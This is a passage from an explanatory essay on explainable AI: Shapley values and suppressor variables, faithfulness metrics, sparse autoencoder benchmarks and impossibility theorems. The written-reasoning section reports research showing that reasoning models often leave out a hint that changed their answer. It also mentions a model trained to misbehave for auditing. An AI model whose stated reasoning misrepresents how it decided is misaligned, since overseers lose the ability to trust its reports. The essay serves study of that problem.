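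Discrimination is another concern. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that values computed as if features were independent can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes, ethnicity gets a marginal value of exactly zero, whereas conditional values can reveal the link. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without giving it their body mass index (BMI). Conditional values still gave BMI some importance because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such stand-ins.

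Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they give an experiment supporting each option. In the first, they trained a model on real loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by each type of Shapley value, then set the features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value equals the change from setting a feature to its average. The test also measured only the model's predicted risk, not whether applicants became better able to repay a loan.

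The other experiment used real gene measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did. The model was a Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so the dropped genes got marginal values of zero. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want the whole group.

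It is roughly right that marginal values suit questions about the model. But conditional values don't always suit questions about the world, even when there are only two features.

### A feature that helps without being related to the outcome

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe an outcome $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_2$ is independent of $Y$, and

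$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

The best model adds the features together. Since $x_1 + x_2 = Y$, it is never wrong.

They leave the variables abstract, but the variables could describe the hospital's tests. Let $Y$ be +1 for people with the disease and −1 for people without it, and suppose that half of those tested have it. $X_1$ is the blood level of a marker that the disease raises. $X_2$ is how much water the person drank that morning, which dilutes the blood and lowers the marker. $X_2$ is measured relative to the average amount and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. How much people drink doesn't depend on whether they have the disease.

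A doctor who knew only how much someone drank could do no better than guess. If she knew only the marker, she could diagnose everyone whose level is above zero and be right about 84% of the time. With both numbers, the model is always right because it can use water intake to correct for the dilution. Water intake is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that still improves prediction because it cancels noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give age as a more realistic example. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age, yet a model would still need age to determine whether someone's blood pressure is unusual.

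The man has the disease and drank a lot of water, so $Y = 1$, $X_2 = 2$ and $X_1 = -1$. His marker is typical of a healthy person, so the diagnosis surprised his doctor. The model outputs −1 + 2 = 1.

The model is linear with both weights equal to 1, and both features average zero, so his marginal Shapley values are −1 for the marker and +2 for the water.

The conditional values need four expected outputs:

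- With nothing known, the expected output is 0.
- With only the water known, it is still 0, because drinking is unrelated to the disease.
- With only the marker known, it is −0.76. A level of −1 is the average for healthy people and two standard deviations below the average for sick people. The chance that he is sick is therefore $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2})$, or 12%, and 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × (−1) = −0.76.
- With both known, it is 1.

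| Order of revealing | Credit to marker | Credit to water |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, then water | −0.76 − 0 = −0.76 | 1 − (−0.76) = +1.76 |
| Water, then marker | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (the conditional Shapley value) | +0.12 | +0.88 |

Either way, water intake gets most of the credit. A doctor who read the scores as facts about the disease would conclude that drinking a lot of water is a sign of it. Conditional values do reflect something true about the data here, since water intake is informative once the marker is known. But few people would guess that a score of 0.88 means this.

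### The statistical association property

When people hear that a feature is important, they tend to assume that it has something to do with the outcome. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned this assumption into a minimum requirement, which later papers call the statistical association property. A method has the property if any feature $j$ with a nonzero score $e_j$ is statistically associated with the outcome:

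$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

Here $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The requirement applies in only one direction, so a method may give zero to a feature that is associated with the outcome.

Most popular methods fail the test in the hospital example:

| Method | What the score measures | Marker | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | 1 | 1 |
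| Marginal Shapley value | Share of the man's output | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | Share of the man's output | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature among patients | 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that brings the man's output to 0, the border between diagnoses | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the model's output | 1 | 0 |

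In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived general formulas for a similar problem with adjustable noise. LIME, integrated gradients and partial dependence plots also gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, gave it zero, as did a few other methods based on how each feature varies with the output across the data. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not reliably exclude suppressors, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the feature it corrects.

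How much harm the error does in practice depends on how common strong suppressors are, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say it may differ considerably between fields. But the error can affect each of the main uses of feature attribution.

People use attributions to diagnose models. A hospital's model that gives weight to a patient's sex may be biased, or it may be subtracting a difference in a marker's normal level between men and women. In the second case, its diagnoses would be less accurate without that information. An image classifier that recognizes horses by a photographer's watermark has learned a shortcut and may fail on other photographs. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a watermark may also get high importance in a model that uses it only to remove noise, and that model need not do worse on images without one. Attributions alone cannot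 distinguish these two uses of a watermark.

When scientists use attributions to look for new relationships, a suppressor is a false lead. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. A heatmap may highlight both regions, and a researcher might then spend years studying the unaffected one.

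People also use attributions and counterfactuals as advice on what to change. Under the counterfactual in the table, the man would lower his marker and drink less water, which would move the model's output toward "healthy" but leave him just as ill. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the real outcome. The problem is milder for the loan applicant. A higher income on her form would get her the loan but might not make her more likely to repay it.

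### When no single feature is associated with the outcome

The statistical association property has its own weakness, which is that it does not handle cases where the information lies only in the relationship between features. Suppose two fair coins each score +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the outcome is the product of the two scores. Neither coin by itself is associated with the outcome, so the property forbids crediting either, even though together they determine the outcome completely. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their definition.

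Repairing the definition by also crediting features that become informative in combination would give the water credit again. Like each coin, the water is uninformative by itself but very informative once the other feature is known. The two cases differ causally, because the coins produce the outcome while the water only disturbs a measurement. Data on the features and the outcome may not be enough to tell these cases apart.

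Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, therefore use causal knowledge. Their version of Shapley values measures what a feature would reveal about the outcome if someone had set the other features by hand instead of observing them. If a technician sets the marker to −1, the marker no longer depends on water or on the disease, so knowing the water intake reveals nothing about the disease. Water gets exactly 0, and the marker keeps its 0.12. Each coin, by contrast, still gets credit.

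The method can also correct the sign of a score. Martin and Haufe simulated patients in whom high BMI was positively associated with diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values scored it as evidence against the disease. This happened because the model also used the patients' blood sugar, and a heavy person's high blood sugar is partly explained by weight. The causal version scored high BMI as evidence for diabetes.

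However, the man's two scores now add up to 0.12 while the model's output is 1, so the method gives up the property that made Shapley values attractive for dividing a prediction. The method also requires knowing which variables cause which, and Martin and Haufe admit that this often takes expert knowledge. It does not apply directly to images, because a given pixel means something different in every picture.

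### "But the model does use it"

Defenders of ordinary attributions can reply that the formula is $x_1 + x_2$, so the model uses the water reading, and a method that scores water at zero hides this. Wilming, Budding and colleagues agree that knowing which inputs influence the output may help with debugging, but they object that correlated features cannot vary independently in real data.

The hospital example makes it possible to check the reply by changing one thing at a time.

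| What changes | Marker | Water | Model's output | Does he have the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A clerk types 0 for water by mistake | −1 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| He really drinks an average amount | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A drug lowers his marker by 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 | Yes |

The clerk's mistake lowers the output by 2, exactly as the marginal value of +2 for water implies, so the reply is correct about the model. But if the man really drinks less, his marker rises by the same amount and the output stays where it was. The model includes water intake so that its diagnosis does not depend on how much people drink. "Does the model use water intake?" and "Would drinking less have changed the diagnosis?" sound like the same question, but here the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no.

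Questions about altered inputs come up in practice. An engineer may want to know which faulty sensor would do the most harm, and a bank may want to know which false statement on a form would help an applicant most. Marginal values are a reasonable tool for both questions. But they are misleading to a doctor who wants to understand a disease, unless someone explains that they describe how the model responds to altered inputs.

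### Would a simpler model help?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using models that people can read directly, rather than separate explanations, when decisions have serious consequences. If a separate explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, it would *be* the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

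Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model to explain its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those two factors. She thinks the journalists mistook a pattern in the data for a fact about the model, the reverse of the doctor's mistake about water.

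COMPAS requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, more than half of all forms contain an error. Rudin reports that three short rules about age, sex and past offenses predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data whose features already mean something to people. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data. This is a strong argument for trying a simple model first, though it is weaker for images or text, where she concedes that deep learning has major advantages.

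Haufe and colleagues answer that simple models share the problem. The hospital's model is a sum of two numbers, and hardly any model is easier to read, yet a doctor could still take its equal weights to mean that water and the marker are equally good signs of the disease. If the two features were independent, that interpretation would be correct, because the model would be adding up two separate pieces of evidence. The formula is the same in both cases, so the doctor can distinguish them only by knowing where the data came from. Using fewer features leaves less to check, but a model without the water reading would be right 84% of the time instead of always.

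Rudin and Haufe's group disagree less than they seem to. Rudin states that by "explanation" she means how a model works, not how the world works. A readable model does explain itself completely in that sense, and it gives an expert a better chance of working out what the model is doing. A doctor who sees the formula can work out that the model is correcting the marker for dilution, but only if she already knows that water dilutes blood.

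### Starting from the problem

Haufe and colleagues blame much of the confusion on researchers who invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They propose working in the opposite order, which for the hospital might go as follows:

1. Find out what people need to know and state it as a formal problem. The doctor wants to know which measurements are signs of the disease.
2. Decide what would make an answer correct. At a minimum, a measurement unrelated to the disease must get a score of zero.
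3. Design a method and work out when it meets this criterion. Pattern does so in the linear example. Gjølbye and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which needs representative training data.
4. Validate the method on data with a known answer, such as simulated patients whose water intake has no connection to the disease.

Researchers would improve other qualities, such as robustness, only after this. Haufe and colleagues suggest that researchers agree on the formal criterion with the people who will use the explanations, since no proof can show that it matches what they wanted. They also describe the statistical association property as necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes. For example, a measurement can pass the test because it is a symptom of a disease, and treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

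Sometimes the second step shows that a question can't be answered from the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and others, who defined good advice to a refused applicant as the smallest set of real actions that would change the model's decision. Karimi and colleagues showed that finding those actions generally requires complete knowledge of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. For instance, changing jobs to earn more might also shorten her time with her current employer, which might lower her chances of approval. A bank can calculate the model's decision for different numbers on her form, but it would need to know much more about her life to tell her what to do.

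## Faithfulness: scores and benchmarks for correctness

Once researchers have decided what an explanation should measure, they still have to check whether it is correct. Critics argue that the field often skips this step. People want an explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they can't compare it with the truth, only with what they expected. If researchers accept explanations because they look right, they will miss errors that match their expectations.

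Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. A judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may rely on reasons the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg say this may be the worst case.

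An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. LIME's explanation that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting" looks absurd but was correct. Someone judging it by plausibility might have rejected it. A strange explanation can mean that the method is wrong or that the model is, and the explanation alone isn't enough to tell which.

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and make better decisions. User satisfaction is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise satisfaction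 regardless of their quality, so comparing a new method with no explanation at all proves little.

### How researchers check explanations

The three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed differ in who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who and what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Do students score better after getting homework hints from the system? |
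| Human-grounded | Any people, simplified task | Given an input and an explanation, can people predict the model's output? |
| Functionally grounded | No people, a formal measure | How few features does the explanation use? |

An evaluation at any of these levels may fail to test faithfulness. One human-grounded test asks people to pick the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. Asking people to predict the model's output is a better test, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, though people may also guess correctly from common sense. Most attempts to measure faithfulness directly are at the third level.

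*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014–2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Only 22% ran a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the subject.

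The share of papers relying only on anecdotes was falling, but quantitative evaluations don't always test correctness. Coherence, one of the two properties researchers measured most often, is agreement with what people already believe, so it measures plausibility. Many of the papers with quantitative evaluations measured only one property.

In the newer audit by Moshkovitz and colleagues, just over half of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. Their survey of 34 people who use these methods was less encouraging. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used quantitative measures, and eight had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is sensible when the question is about the world, but it is a poor test of faithfulness because an expert on loans, for example, doesn't know what a particular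 network does with an application.

### Deleting the important features

The most common faithfulness scores rest on a simple idea. If an explanation has found the features that matter, deleting them should change the output a lot. For an image classifier, the procedure is:

1. Rank the pixels by the explanation's scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value, such as gray, and record the model's confidence in its original answer.
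3. Replace the next pixels as well, and continue for $L$ steps.
4. Average the drops in confidence.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write the score for one image as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps. Suppose confidence starts at 0.9 and one explanation's ranking lowers it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The drops are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the score is 1.7/4 = 0.425. A second ranking that gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 scores only 0.25, because it found the important pixels later. Insertion scores reverse the procedure, starting from a blank image and adding the top-ranked pixels first.

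The result depends on the replacement value, even for a linear model. Suppose feature A has weight 3 and value 1, and feature B has weight 1 and value 5. Setting A to zero changes the output by 3 and setting B to zero changes it by 5, so B should rank first. If the researcher adds random noise instead, the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much through A, so A should rank first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, integrated gradients is among the best methods when features are set to zero, and the plain gradient is best when noise is added. They also tested more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier and found that the ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement.

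Deletion also creates images unlike any in the model's training data, so a fall in confidence may only reflect how unfamiliar the images are. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

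More natural replacements help only partly. Picard and colleagues found that existing replacements either left information in the image or made it look unnatural. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the methods' insertion score came from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest generating, for each model, a replacement image that activates none of the model's high-level features. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural.

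Redundancy would remain a problem even with a more natural replacement. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a network that detects either of two patterns. If an input contains both, deleting one leaves the output unchanged, so that pattern scores as unimportant even though the network responds to it.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to test whether accuracy falls because deleting pixels removes information or because the altered images confuse the network. They delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. They do this five times for each method and each amount of deletion. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels held information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere.

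One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

In ROAR tests on real photographs, popular methods such as plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients found important pixels no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

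But ROAR judges an explanation of one network by testing a new one. Suppose an image has two pixels, the first alone determines the correct label, and a badly trained network uses the second. A faithful explanation names the second pixel, but after that pixel is deleted, the new network can still read the label from the first, so ROAR gives the explanation a poor score. An explanation that always names the first pixel gets a perfect score, whichever network it is supposed to describe. ROAR therefore tends to measure which pixels are informative about the label rather than which pixels the model uses.

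The two-pixel example is adapted from a proof in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) by Song, Cha and Seo, who also found the problem in practice. They blurred the heatmaps from several methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small.

The shape of the deleted area seems to explain much of this. Song and colleagues deleted half the pixels in photographs of birds at random, and retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy. When they instead deleted one randomly placed rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. Neither choice used information about the network, but the rectangle would score much better on ROAR as an explanation. Researchers who use ROAR should therefore compare a method with random deletions of a similar shape.

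### How often the scores disagree

Correctly calculated faithfulness scores can conflict. Suppose a bank's model gives a refusal score of 0.9 to an applicant who has been bankrupt, has a low income and wants a large loan. One explanation names bankruptcy as the reason for the refusal, and another names her low income. The bankruptcy explanation does better on a test that keeps only the named feature, because bankruptcy alone gives a score of 0.6 and low income alone gives 0.2. The income explanation does better on a test that removes the named feature, because the score falls to 0.6 without the low income but stays at 0.9 without the bankruptcy.

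| Reason named | Score with only this reason | Score without this reason | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

Bankruptcy scores better on sufficiency, which measures whether the named reason is enough to produce the output. Income scores better on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls without the named reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also give the opposite ranking to infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation's scores predict the changes in output when someone alters the input.

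Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever uses a score must justify it for the setting. American lenders, for instance, must send refused applicants a notice of the principal reasons. Comprehensiveness would suit an applicant who wants to improve her chances, because clearing the bankruptcy from her record would not lower her refusal score. But Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons and found that the rules and purpose of the notices justified only some of its choices.

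The largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), ranked 17 methods with 20 scores, covering faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, across several data sets and networks. For each method, it tested whether the scores agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. For four of the methods on images, including occlusion, the original deletion method, the scores agreed this closely in only about 27% of cases. For three others, all related to SHAP, they did so in a large majority. The 27% figure may somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a test with few scores can miss real agreement.

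Later comparisons are also mixed. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, five faithfulness scores ranked methods similarly, but two others did not correlate with the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a score for how well a simple predictor built from an explanation reproduces the model. The new score's rankings correlated at 0.45 and 0.43 with those of two established scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

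*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. This makes it harder for researchers to select only the score on which their new method wins. But agreement between scores is weak evidence of faithfulness if they all rely on deleting features in the same way, because they may share the same fault.

### Benchmarks with known answers

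Researchers can avoid these problems by building test cases with known answers. For networks that classify graphs, they plant a small pattern, such as five points joined in the shape of a house, in a random graph and let the pattern determine the correct label. They then check whether an explanation method finds the house. Wilming and colleagues made artificial images in which they knew which pixels were related to the label. Most methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP, could not distinguish those pixels from suppressor variables.

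The researcher has to make sure that the network learned the planted rule. If it learned a shortcut instead, a faithful explanation will show the shortcut and be scored as wrong. Nauta and colleagues advise checking that the network is almost perfectly accurate, which makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule out one that works equally well on the test data.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of sparse autoencoders on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. The autoencoders had the right number of features and the right level of sparsity. Three types reproduced 67–73% of the variation in the activity but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

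Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark whose features are correlated and form hierarchies, as researchers expect in language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how to use a version with 16,384 features to check other benchmarks. Researchers train many autoencoders on the artificial activity and measure how closely each one's features match the true features and whether they are active at the right times. They then check whether popular benchmark scores, normally used when the true features are unknown, rise and fall with these measures.

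*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five real language models. One part of the benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behavior, so it has some of the weaknesses of deletion scores. The other part tests whether a method can find where the model stores a variable that the task should involve, such as the digit carried in an addition. Researchers change the value stored at the location the method identifies and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

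The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples where researchers have specified the variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Entrants in a later contest, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), made the kind of measurable progress that critics say the field lacks. They improved circuit finding by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

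### AxBench and the case against sparse autoencoders

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat much simpler methods on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each task from existing labels for autoencoder features, so an autoencoder supposedly had a feature for every concept.

In the detection task, a method had to detect whether a text contained a concept. A language model wrote the texts, including hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it write about the concept while following an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which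 is zero if any of them is zero.

One simple competitor, the difference in means, was among the best methods at detection. It takes the model's average internal activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by further training. The autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

Their failure at detection is the more serious result for faithfulness. If a label says that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature should be active on texts about the bridge and inactive on others. Steering partly measures usefulness, so better results from a prompt don't show that any label is false.

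*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that researchers had chosen and labeled the features badly, so they matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, steering did nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. It still did worse than prompting, though they note that the comparison may be unfair because companies train these models to follow instructions.

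The rebuttal shows that some autoencoder features are much better than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches in each run, after removing features that seemed unlikely to steer well, and they tuned the strength of each feature separately. They also needed labeled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who picks a feature from an existing list still has little reason to trust its label without testing it.

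### Written reasoning

Language models' written reasoning is unusually plausible because companies train them to write clearly and convincingly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithful reasoning as steps that capture the model's internal decision process. It warns that other researchers use "faithful" for text that sticks to the user's input, and a model can stick to the input while misreporting how it reached its answer.

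Researchers can test for one kind of unfaithfulness by adding something that changes a model's answer and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favored one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are old, and current ones may behave differently. The test can show that an explanation leaves out a cause, but not that the rest of the explanation is true.

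There is some evidence that plausible explanations are more likely to be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares plausibility ratings given by GPT-4o with a faithfulness score based on activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activity with activity from another run. The two were positively correlated across models, perhaps because more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on both. The sample was small, and a correlation across models would not show which of a single model's explanations are faithful.

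### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some limits on feature attribution are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim consider methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and some baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each.

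According to the theorems, scores from such a method may be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. This applies when the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is with neural networks.

For example, suppose two models use only income, both have an average output of 0.5, and both give an applicant 0.7. Completeness requires her income score to be +0.2 in both. In the first model, the output rises steadily with income, so a small raise would help her. In the second, it peaks just below her income and then falls, so the same raise would hurt her. No rule based only on the score can tell the models apart.

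The theorems concern the worst case, so SHAP may still work on the networks people actually train. They don't apply to a known linear model, where the scores reveal the weights, or to methods without both properties, such as the plain gradient. SHAP also remains a correct way to share out a prediction, but the theorems rule out a general guarantee that the shares can be used to answer other questions.

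To find out whether a small raise would help the applicant, the bank can instead increase the income on her form and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing once someone has stated the task.

### Do known answers exist only in toy cases?

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that a method that fails on artificial data may still work on real models. Chaszczewicz agrees that results from data with known answers do not necessarily carry over to the data someone cares about. An artificial case may also suit some methods better than others.

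The reply is weaker when the artificial case is easier than the real one. The tests of autoencoders generate activity as a sum of a few separate features, which is what autoencoders assume. If a method fails even when its assumptions hold, we need other evidence that it works when they may not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that their artificial data reproduced several problems seen in real language models, including good reconstruction with poor features. Success on artificial data deserves more caution than failure, particularly if real networks store information differently. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main function, these benchmarks may test for a problem that real models seldom have.

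Researchers can also plant known answers in full-sized models. The Anthropic team that gave AI agents tools to investigate a language model knew what the agents should find, because it had trained the model to misbehave. The researchers who slipped hints into questions also knew what to look for. Such tests cover only the planted behavior.

### What a convincing correctness test needs

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires any test of an explanation to be one that the explanation could fail, because other tests would accept almost any explanation. Before running a test, researchers should state which result would count against the explanation.

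Altered inputs should resemble those the model normally receives, or researchers should measure how much of the effect comes from the inputs being unusual. The explanation method should also outperform a simple baseline that uses no knowledge of the model. Hooker and colleagues used two such baselines, a random ranking and an edge-detection filter for images, and both revealed weaknesses in methods that had looked convincing. Testing the method on cases with known answers, including one with redundant features, would reveal other faults.

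Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers should stop classifying methods as either faithful or unfaithful. An explanation leaves things out, so someone can nearly always find an input where it fails. They suggest reporting how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough for movie reviews but not for question answering.

The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it predicts what the model will do in new cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or it might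 respond to men. Both explanations fit every training example. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them, because the neuron should be inactive if it responds to doctors and active if it responds to men.

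## Severe tests: whether a method also explains a random network

An explanation can pass a test and still be false. The more likely a false explanation is to fail the test, the stronger the evidence from passing it. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a claim's flaws, had there been any. In her view, we have evidence for a claim only if it has passed a severe test.

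Suppose a bank says its lending model relies on income, because SHAP gave income a large score and a loan officer found this reasonable. The officer would have found it reasonable whatever the model did, so this approval is hardly evidence. A more severe test is to change the incomes on a thousand applications and run the model again. If the model ignored income, its outputs would all stay the same.

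A severe test rarely accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. For a method that reports which features a model uses, the corresponding error rates are how often it reports a feature the model doesn't use and how often it misses one the model does use.

LIME and SHAP usually come with neither rate. The textbook formulas for how far off a linear regression coefficient might be don't apply to LIME, because it samples and weights data in an unusual way. The bootstrap would help, but it takes much more computing time, and speed is one of the attractions of these methods. LIME will also fit its linear formula to any model, including a network with random weights. Such a network is a useful test case because it has learned nothing for a method to find.

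### The dead salmon

In a similar test in 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs.

The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Suppose a scan divides a brain into 10,000 small volumes, and each has a 1% chance of seeming active from noise alone. About 100 will seem active even if the animal is dead. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a volume would count as active only if noise had at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing its result.

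*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and reproduces the error using BERT, an older language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Some measures of the random network's activity correlated significantly, at the usual 5% threshold, with whether a film review was positive. These correlations would no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

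However, a correction is not always enough. A probe trained on the random network's activity also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this need not be a fluke. Unlike a dead salmon, which can't see the photographs, a random network processes its input. It turns each word into numbers and mixes them, and a review containing "wonderful" still produces a different result from one containing "awful". A probe can learn that difference even though the network was never trained.

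### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

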